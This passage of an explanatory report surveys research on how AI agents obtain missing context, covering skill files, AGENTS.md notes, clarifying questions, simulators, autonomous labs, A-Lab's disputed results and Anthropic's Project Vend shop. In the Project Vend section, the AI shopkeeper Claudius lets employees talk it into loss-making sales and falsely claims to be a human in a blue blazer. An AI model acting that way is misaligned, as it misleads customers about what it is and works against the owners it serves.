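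Li and colleagues also asked three of the combinations to write their own skills for each task and then use them. The table shows the change in success compared with having no skill.

| Model and software | Experts' skills | The model's own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

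*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that the drop was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the experiment. The survey suggests that models cannot yet reliably write the knowledge that they benefit from reading.

That may be too strong, because the models had little chance to learn anything worth writing down. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that they wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. Writing notes cannot give a model a fact it lacks, so at best the notes could organise what it already knew. GPT-4o's guidance for maths tutors was useful partly because GPT-4o had first studied experts' replies.

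Missing knowledge was only part of the problem. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes never opened the skills they had written, and that writing them took effort that could have gone into the task. Some skills also contained errors stated with confidence, which the models that wrote them then followed.

*Skill∞* (2026) reports a better result for machine-written instructions, using a method that starts with a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench tasks, agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with these improved skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with skills that models had simply written for themselves. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the set of tasks has changed over time, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those from Li's team. The comparison within *Skill∞* still suggests that models can write useful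 instructions if they can find out which version works better. For a pump, they would need to find out how earlier pumps had performed.

A model also has to pick the right skill. In SkillsBench, each task came with only its own skills, and models usually opened them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) added irrelevant skills from a collection of about 34,000, and success fell substantially even though the right skills were still available.

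### Notes for programming agents

Programmers often leave notes for AI agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Such a file might describe how a program is organised, which tools to use and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one, yet the files seem to help surprisingly little.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' notes raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, while notes written by the agents' own models lowered it by 2 points. Either change could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of notes was statistically significant, so people's notes were somewhat better than models', as in SkillsBench. The models' notes also raised the cost of each task by more than 20%.

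The agents followed the notes. When the notes mentioned a tool called uv, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. But overviews of the project did not help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could find those files by searching.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) reached a similar result with 17 tasks and newer models. Claude Code succeeded 53% of the time without notes and 56% with them, while Codex succeeded 59% of the time without notes and 57% with them. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since even a true difference of 30 percentage points would have reached statistical significance only 57% of the time.

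Khatri also read the attempts that had nearly passed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than facts about the project. In one task, a program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. Khatri calls this a poor design choice. One could also say that the agent lacked a fact, since it didn't know what the maintainers wanted and their notes didn't include this.

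Both studies probably underestimate how much notes can improve usefulness. They counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests, and tests rarely check whether code follows a project's conventions. The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected some for breaking those conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite every task description to make it detailed and precise, which left less for the notes to add. They still recommend using notes for unusual requirements that an agent could not learn from the rest of the project.

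One of Khatri's projects had such a note, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without it, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the developers' notes in its prompt, it ran the full set 2.4 times and finished about 23% sooner. The speedup is uncertain because only five tasks came from this project, but it is what one would expect when a note supplies a fact that is hard to learn by reading code.

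Lee thinks knowledge is lost when a model relies on notes, because notes can hold only what someone has managed to put into words. The evidence is more encouraging for facts that people can state. A short note helps when it contains something the model could not find itself, but a long one mostly adds to the cost.

### What happens when facts go missing from a request

A model with no suitable document or note can still ask someone. To study this, Pu, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (*LHAW*, 2026) removed facts from the instructions for tasks that models could do. They used three existing sets of tasks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, the collection of programming problems that Kaddour and colleagues also drew on.

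The team sorted the removed facts into four kinds. The last two columns below show how often Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on MCP-Atlas tasks, first without and then with the option to ask a simulated user questions. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Kind of fact | Example of a request that lacks it | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
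| Goal: what the result should be | Write a summary, for an unnamed reader | 42% | 73% |
| Constraint: a rule or limit | List the top customers, with no measure of "top" | 37% | 78% |
| Input: which file, source or tool to use | Use the latest data, with no location | 41% | 84% |
| Context: background knowledge | Send a report to the team, without naming the team | 92% | 92% |

The last row does not show that context rarely matters. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 12 tasks, and "critical context" covers all four kinds, not just the last. In the pump example, the height of the tank would count as an input or a constraint.

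To create these incomplete requests, a language model split each set of instructions into separate facts and estimated how much each one mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. The team gave priority to facts that seemed important and hard to guess, and the model then deleted one or two of them.

Pu and colleagues decided whether a deletion was harmful by running agents on each shortened request several times and looking at the results, rather than by relying on these estimates.

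- If every attempt failed, they called the missing fact outcome-critical.
- If some attempts succeeded but the results varied, they called the request divergent.
- If the attempts reliably reached the same successful result, they called the deletion benign, because the agents had been able to work out the missing fact.

Deleting a detail from a request sometimes produced a different task instead of an incomplete one. For example, without the age range, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, which an agent can complete correctly by listing everyone. The team removed such cases and kept 285 requests.

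With complete instructions, Opus 4.5 succeeded on all 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, because the team had chosen tasks that it and two other models could do. Its success rate fell to 60.5% when one fact was missing and to 38.7% when two were missing. Letting it ask questions raised those rates by 13.2 and 41.9 points, respectively.

When it could ask questions, Opus 4.5 did slightly better with two facts missing (80.6%) than with one (73.7%). The user had more to tell it when two facts were missing, which helps to explain the larger recovery. But the percentages are consistent with groups of only 62 and 38 tasks, so the difference could easily be chance. The size of the falls also depends on how the team chose its examples. Half of the 100 requests lacked an outcome-critical fact, and ordinary requests may lack one more or less often.

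### Models that ask too much or too little

The five models that Pu and colleagues tested, all from late 2025, differed in how often they asked questions. On the programming problems, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts. Claude's success rate started higher than GPT-5.2's, at 79%, but did not rise.

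Each question a model asks interrupts somebody. A model that reviewed GPT-5.2's questions judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary ones in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. Developers can make a model ask more or less often by changing a sentence in its instructions. When Sonnet 4.5's prompt described the user as a supervisor who was waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points.

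Replacing a detail with a vague phrase sometimes did more harm than deleting it. When the team replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the name could make the gap easier to notice. The old pump drawing gives the model a precise figure, so the model has even less reason to ask.

The timing of a question matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of the incomplete requests from *LHAW* and gave agents the missing fact at fixed points in their work, whether or not the agents had asked for it. The table shows success rates on MCP-Atlas, again counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

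| When the agent received the fact | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The researchers, from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, explain the decline with a simple formula. Let V(t) be the gain in success from learning the fact at time t, and C(t) the share of actions up to then that depended on it. Then

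V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If learning a fact at the start adds 40 points, and half of the actions so far have depended on a wrong guess about it, learning it now adds at most 20 points. The gain may be even smaller because the agent has to undo work. The gain from learning a missing goal dropped from 38 points when the agent learned it 10% of the way through to 10 points at 30%. An agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly all its work, but one that lacks a file can work on other parts of the job and may find the file itself.

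These figures come from 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of fact, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Late answers sometimes still helped. On programming tasks with a missing constraint, agents that learned it 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three models 100 sessions each of simulated office work and let them decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, too late to help much if the missing information was the goal.

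Pu's team had tested the same three models on the same kind of office work, and the models asked questions in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts. The two studies used different selections of tasks and somewhat different software, so a company that wants to know whether a model will ask about a missing fact would have to test it in the company's own set-up.

### Colleagues who do not know the answer

In both studies, a language model with the complete original request played the user. It always had the missing fact, answered at once and never refused. Its main limitation was in *LHAW*, where it answered only questions about the removed facts and otherwise told the agent to use its judgement. A real colleague might volunteer something more useful than what the agent asked for.

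A real colleague might also not know the answer. Across all 100 MCP-Atlas requests, asking raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78%. If colleagues had known the answer for only 60% of the requests where asking helped, and their other replies had made no difference, the gain would have shrunk from 31 points to about 19, for a success rate of 66%. Wrong answers would have lowered it further. For example, if the model had asked the engineer who ordered the pump how tall the tank was, he might well have looked it up in the same drawing and given the wrong answer, 18 metres.

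People who know a fact may be unable to put it into words, like Shaw's plant operators, or unwilling to share it, like some of the workers in the survey by Cullen and colleagues. At the Petrolia plant, the operators could have stated the critical fact in a sentence, but the supervisor's questions did not cover it. A model asking the same questions would have got the same answers. It would have done better to ask what operators do that the procedures don't mention, or what they would warn a newcomer about.

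Documents, notes and questions can therefore supply a missing fact only if somebody knows it and can state it, and if the model looks for it in the right place. The pump job could meet all these conditions, but the wind-farm foundations could not, because nobody involved knew the standard was wrong.

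## Whether simulations, experiments and live use reveal useful work

The error in the standard came to light when the wind-farm foundations began to fail. A failure like this can reveal a fact that nobody could have stated. A company can learn such facts before it builds anything by simulating a design, running an experiment or trying the design on a few customers. Trials closer to real use require people to supply fewer facts in advance, but they usually cost more and take longer.

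### Simulators as judges of engineering designs

In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used simulators to judge designs from 12 models or versions of models. They set 101 tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures, control systems and computer chips. A typical control task is to choose settings that keep a stirred tank at the right temperature. Too many settings would work for an answer key to list them all, so a program simulates the tank with the model's settings and measures, for example, how long the temperature takes to settle and how far it overshoots. A design passes if it meets every requirement.

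OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average pass rate of 34.4%, compared with 15.7% for GPT-4o. Results varied a lot by field. o3 passed 63% of the time in robotics, but no model passed any task in analog chip design. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones would probably score higher.

Guo and colleagues then let four models revise their designs on 71 of the tasks. After each attempt, the model received its score, the measurements and the simulator's error messages. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks, though the models still failed at analog chips.

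Some of that rise probably came from more attempts. In the main test, each model tried every task three times. Of the tasks o3 passed at least once, it passed 61% all three times. Together with its average pass rate, this implies that o3 passed 40% to 46% of the tasks at least once without feedback. Ten attempts without feedback would have been a fairer comparison. Feedback probably did help, since AlphaEvolve did worse when its models could not see earlier results.

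Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks and chose the measures. Each supplied a description, a marking scheme, a simulation and a design that passed, and professors reviewed them. Guo and colleagues also had a model check whether each description contained enough information to solve the task, and the task's author filled any gaps it found. This made the test fair but removed the problem of missing context, so the 34% pass rate is for models given all the information they need.

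Even so, the models' designs often broke limits stated in the task. Guo and colleagues examined why designs from three models failed, allowing more than one cause per design. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, broken limits made up 32% of the causes, lack of engineering knowledge another 32%, and calculation errors 6%. A simulator is good at catching broken limits, and once somebody has written it, each further run costs little, although a third of these tasks need specialist software such as MATLAB. But nobody built the designs, so we don't know whether they would have been useful. METR's code reviews showed that many patches can pass automatic tests and still be unacceptable to the people who would have to use them.

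### Why a simulator shares the gaps in its data

A simulator can do the physics perfectly and still give the wrong answer about a particular plant. Suppose the replacement pump from the earlier example can lift water at most 30 metres, and can lift it less far as the flow increases. If Q is the flow in cubic metres an hour,

lift the pump provides = 30 − 0.005Q².

The water has to rise to the tank's inlet and overcome friction, which costs 4 metres of lift at a flow of 40 and grows with the square of the flow. According to the drawings,

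lift the system needs = 18 + 0.0025Q².

The flow settles where the two are equal. That gives 12 = 0.0075Q², so Q is 40, the flow the plant wanted. But the real inlet is 35 metres up, and the pump cannot reach it at any flow. The simulator gives 40 because its builder took the figure of 18 from the drawing, and running it again would not change the result. The shared-gap argument applies to a simulator as much as to a second model.

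A simulator can still show which facts are worth checking. If the inlet were at 24 metres instead of 18, the flow would fall to 28 cubic metres an hour, and at 30 metres no water would arrive. Doubling the friction alone would reduce the flow only to 35. A model that ran these variations would have good reason to confirm the height of the inlet before the roughness of the pipe, but it would still have to get the true height from outside the simulation.

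### 36,000 recipes for making a protein

Experiments don't require anyone to write down all the relevant facts, because materials behave as they do whether or not anyone understands why. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a large trial of this kind in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran it to lower the cost of making protein without growing living cells. The method mixes DNA, salts, sugars and other chemicals with an extract from broken-up bacteria, which contains the machinery that builds proteins. The ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict.

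GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures. Ginkgo's robots combined the ingredients in tiny wells, usually left them for 20 hours and measured how much protein had formed. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. In six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 different mixtures. The cheapest cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that Smith and colleagues calculated from the best published result. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

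People chose the measure, the cost per gram of a single protein. They picked a protein that glows green so that an instrument could estimate the amount from the light. Although the lab was described as "autonomous", people also had to solve problems by hand. After the first batches, GPT-5 noted that results from wells with identical contents varied by more than 40%. To find the causes, Ginkgo's staff had to test the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some that the robots could not dispense accurately and changed others to stop solids from forming, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

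GPT-5 also asked for ingredients that the laboratory did not stock, and the staff bought those they could find. Some had proved important in the best published recipe, and GPT-5 suggested them before it saw the paper describing that recipe. Its training had evidently given it useful knowledge of the chemistry.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth of six rounds. In that round, GPT-5 got a computer, web access, more detailed data and the rival paper, and Ginkgo's staff had just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Because these changes came together, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

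The published figures allow a rough estimate of where the savings came from. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the rival mixture, which was 30% extract. Ginkgo's standard procedure used 25% extract in every well and about two-fifths less DNA. These smaller doses account for more than four-fifths of the drop in the cost of a litre of mixture, from $1,676 to about $1,280. The rest of the saving per gram came from the higher yield. GPT-5 did not choose the smaller doses, but its recipes had to produce plenty of protein despite them. The 40% saving is therefore a joint result of the model, the staff and the equipment.

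This trial also tested whether a model's opinion could replace some of the experiments. In the first three rounds, a language model playing a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs, and the team used the scores to choose which to run. Some of the best mixtures came from low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds that used no scores. Smith and colleagues could not establish that higher-scoring designs were better.

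### When the test differs from the use

The small wells made it possible to test thousands of mixtures, but reactions in them get less oxygen than those in the 2-millilitre tubes that Smith and colleagues used for their main cost comparison. The difference in oxygen affected which mixture looked best.

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Grams per litre in tubes | Grams per litre in small wells |
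|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest in tubes | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Most consistent across containers | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| Highest yield in small wells | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |

The mixture that was cheapest in tubes made less protein in the small wells than any of the other five finalists. A team that kept only the highest yields from the small wells could easily have discarded it. Smith and colleagues reduced this risk in the fourth round by choosing mixtures with varied ingredients to retest in larger containers. The yields in small wells are also uncertain. One of them, 0.78, has a standard deviation of 0.58.

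How well a recipe works also depends on the protein. Smith and colleagues tried one of the finalist recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard gel detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the laboratory still needed experienced operators. A company making a particular medicine would have to repeat the search with its own protein, or at least check that the recipe worked for it.

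### How A-Lab read its results

Ginkgo's measurements were fairly easy to interpret, because more green light meant more protein. In other experiments, somebody has to work out what the measurement means. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, became well known for running experiments quickly and then for a dispute about what it had made.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* by A-Lab's builders in November 2023, reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials from a list of 58 in 17 days. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), gives lower figures but describes the same method.

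1. The team picked compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, using a database called the Materials Project.
2. Programs trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and the temperature.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and recorded how the product scattered X-rays. Regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles, which gives each crystal a pattern of peaks.
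4. Software compared the peaks with calculated patterns and estimated how much of the powder was the intended compound. More than half counted as a success. Otherwise, A-Lab tried another recipe.

Chemists soon questioned the last step. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds they counted as full successes.

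| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matched the measurement very badly | 18 |
| The team compared the measurement with a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The third problem was the most common. The calculations give each element its own positions in the crystal, but in a real powder similar metals often share positions at random. The disordered powder may then be a compound that chemists have known for decades. One of A-Lab's targets was an oxide of magnesium and nickel. The predicted order of the metals would have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees in the X-ray pattern, but no such peak appeared. Five other compounds were relatives of Naples yellow,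 a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

In three of those five, the metals scatter X-rays so similarly that the pattern could hardly have shown whether they were ordered. This breaks the first condition on a useful test, that the result must depend on the hidden fact. A-Lab also took both its targets and their expected X-ray patterns from the Materials Project, which contains no disordered compounds. The experiment added new information about the powder, but the software interpreted it using the same assumption of order that had gone into the prediction.

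Leeman and colleagues had to recover the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim their readings are definitive. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, had already replied in December 2023 to an earlier version of the criticism on social media. He posted more data supporting the results, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

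In *Author Correction*, later published in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they had meant that the materials were new to A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, with outside reviewers checking the work, and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes but found the other four inconclusive. The team also removed another compound because it had been in the software's training data, and the total is now 36 out of 57.

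The correction and the criticism report different numbers partly because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound. They also disagree about how well many of the patterns fit. If the correction is right, the software judged its own results fairly well, since a careful human check supported 90% of the successes it reported. But the software assessed only whether the powder contained the target, not whether a chemist would call the target new, which was the claim that made the paper famous.

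Leeman and colleagues could state the missing expertise in a few lines, so it was not especially tacit. Researchers should check whether known compounds would explain the measurement just as well before announcing a new material. A developer could build that check into the software, along with a list of known disordered compounds, but outside specialists had to point out that the check was missing.

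### What the failed experiments revealed

In the corrected count, A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and the team traced three of these failures to probable errors in the calculated stability of compounds. One target contained lanthanum, manganese and oxygen, but every attempt produced a simpler compound of the same elements. According to the calculations, that simpler compound was very unstable, although chemists have often made it. A few hours in the furnace exposed an error that more calculations with the same method would have repeated.

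Another 11 targets failed because the reactions were too slow. The researchers reground some of the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures. These steps are routine for a chemist but were not among A-Lab's options. They produced two more of the intended compounds, including the magnesium and nickel oxide that Leeman and colleagues consider already known.

Neither side measured whether any of the materials was useful, for example in making a better battery. The experiments tested only whether a compound would form. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher and also tests how well materials conduct ions in batteries. People still choose the direction of the research, and when a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

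Physical problems like a jammed rack are hard to find by checking a plan. An AI system called AutoLabs writes instructions for a laboratory robot, has a language model review them against a checklist, and corrects any errors found. R&D World reports that the robot could load the instructions for the first four of five test experiments every time, with occasional problems on the fifth. But the full physical robot carried out only two of the five. The trial involved one robot in one laboratory, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

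### A shop that lost money

Customers judge a business, and they may behave in ways that no test designer thought of. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a trial of about a month in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, the model chose the products, set the prices, managed the stock and answered customers. It could search the web and keep notes.

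Anthropic and Andon Labs chose profit as the measure. They told the model, nicknamed Claudius, to earn it by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Profit is a closer measure of usefulness than a simulated score, because customers have to want something enough to pay for it.

Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell things at a substantial loss, particularly cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. At one point, it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. A simulation run beforehand could have included realistic wholesale prices and sensible customers, but its designers probably wouldn't have thought to include a craze for metal cubes or employees who enjoyed talking the shopkeeper into bad deals.

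The real shop revealed these facts, but not knowing them does not explain all the losses. A shopkeeper can tell from an invoice and a price tag that a sale will lose money. Claudius had access to the web and could take notes, so it needed better judgement at least as much as more information. The same was true of the models that broke stated limits in the design tasks.

People did most of the documented learning. For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote its instructions based on the first phase. It also gave Claudius software to track customers. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the new models and tools made the shop profitable, but that legal problems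 and manipulation by customers continued.

It is hard to know which change made the difference. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the two phases because it kept adjusting the system. It could have separated the effects by running one shop with the old model and the new tools, and another with the new model and the old tools. Anthropic could tell from the profits that something was wrong, but not what was causing it.

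Profit is also an incomplete measure, at least at first, because an unlawful deal can increase this week's takings and cost far more later. The shop was a good place to make such mistakes, since the worst likely outcome was an expensive order of metal. A company that gave a model control of a chemical plant would not want to learn from losses this way.

### Failures that take years to appear

A small shop's losses show up within weeks, and a furnace experiment can show within hours whether a compound has formed. It takes much longer to find out whether a new material is any good. *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs*, by the American think tank IFP, says new materials have historically taken an average of 20 years to get from the laboratory into use.

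Even a familiar material can take years to reveal a bad design. Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. Suppose a model designs a welded steel bracket for a machine that loads it 1,000 times a day. The bracket should last 20 years, or 7.3 million loads. Engineers often assume that the life of a welded joint falls with the cube of the stress in each cycle, so

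life = 20 years × (stress in the design ÷ actual stress)³.

Now suppose the plant runs the machine harder than its documents say, so the actual stress is 50% higher. The expected life falls to 20 / 1.5³, or about six years. After one year, this bracket and a good one would both still be holding, so a company that scored designs then would give both full marks. Training the model on those scores would reward the mistake. A model that produced 500 such brackets a year would have nearly 3,000 in service by the time the first ones were due to break.

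Engineers can speed up the test with a machine that applies 20 loads a second and gets through 7.3 million in about four days. But if whoever sets the stress takes it from the same documents, the bracket will pass. The machine also leaves out slow processes such as corrosion. Seawater can pit steel and help cracks grow, but even a four-day test in seawater allows only four days of corrosion instead of 20 years. Heat or saltier water can speed up corrosion, but engineers then need to know how many years of real use each day of the test represents.

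Engineers can sometimes measure the cause of a failure instead of waiting for the failure itself. A strain gauge, which measures how much metal stretches, could reveal the extra stress on the bracket's first day in service. A model could request this reading without first detecting that the documents were wrong, just as it could request a photograph of a pump's nameplate. This works because engineers already know that stress causes fatigue. They would not know which sensor to fit for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

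Trials can also miss rare failures. If a design fails in one job out of 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 trials will all succeed. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 successful trials. Ginkgo could run more than that many reactions because each one used a fiftieth of a millilitre of liquid, but nobody can build 30,000 chemical plants to test a design.

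Experience can make a dangerous arrangement look safe. At Petrolia, every uneventful shift would have made the emergency power supply seem more trustworthy. A technician could have tested it without spilling anything by running a pump on emergency power, with plenty of room in the tank, and triggering the level sensor by hand. The pump would have kept running, showing that the automatic cut-out didn't stop it. But the hazard reviewers assumed the cut-out would work, so nobody had an obvious reason to run the test.
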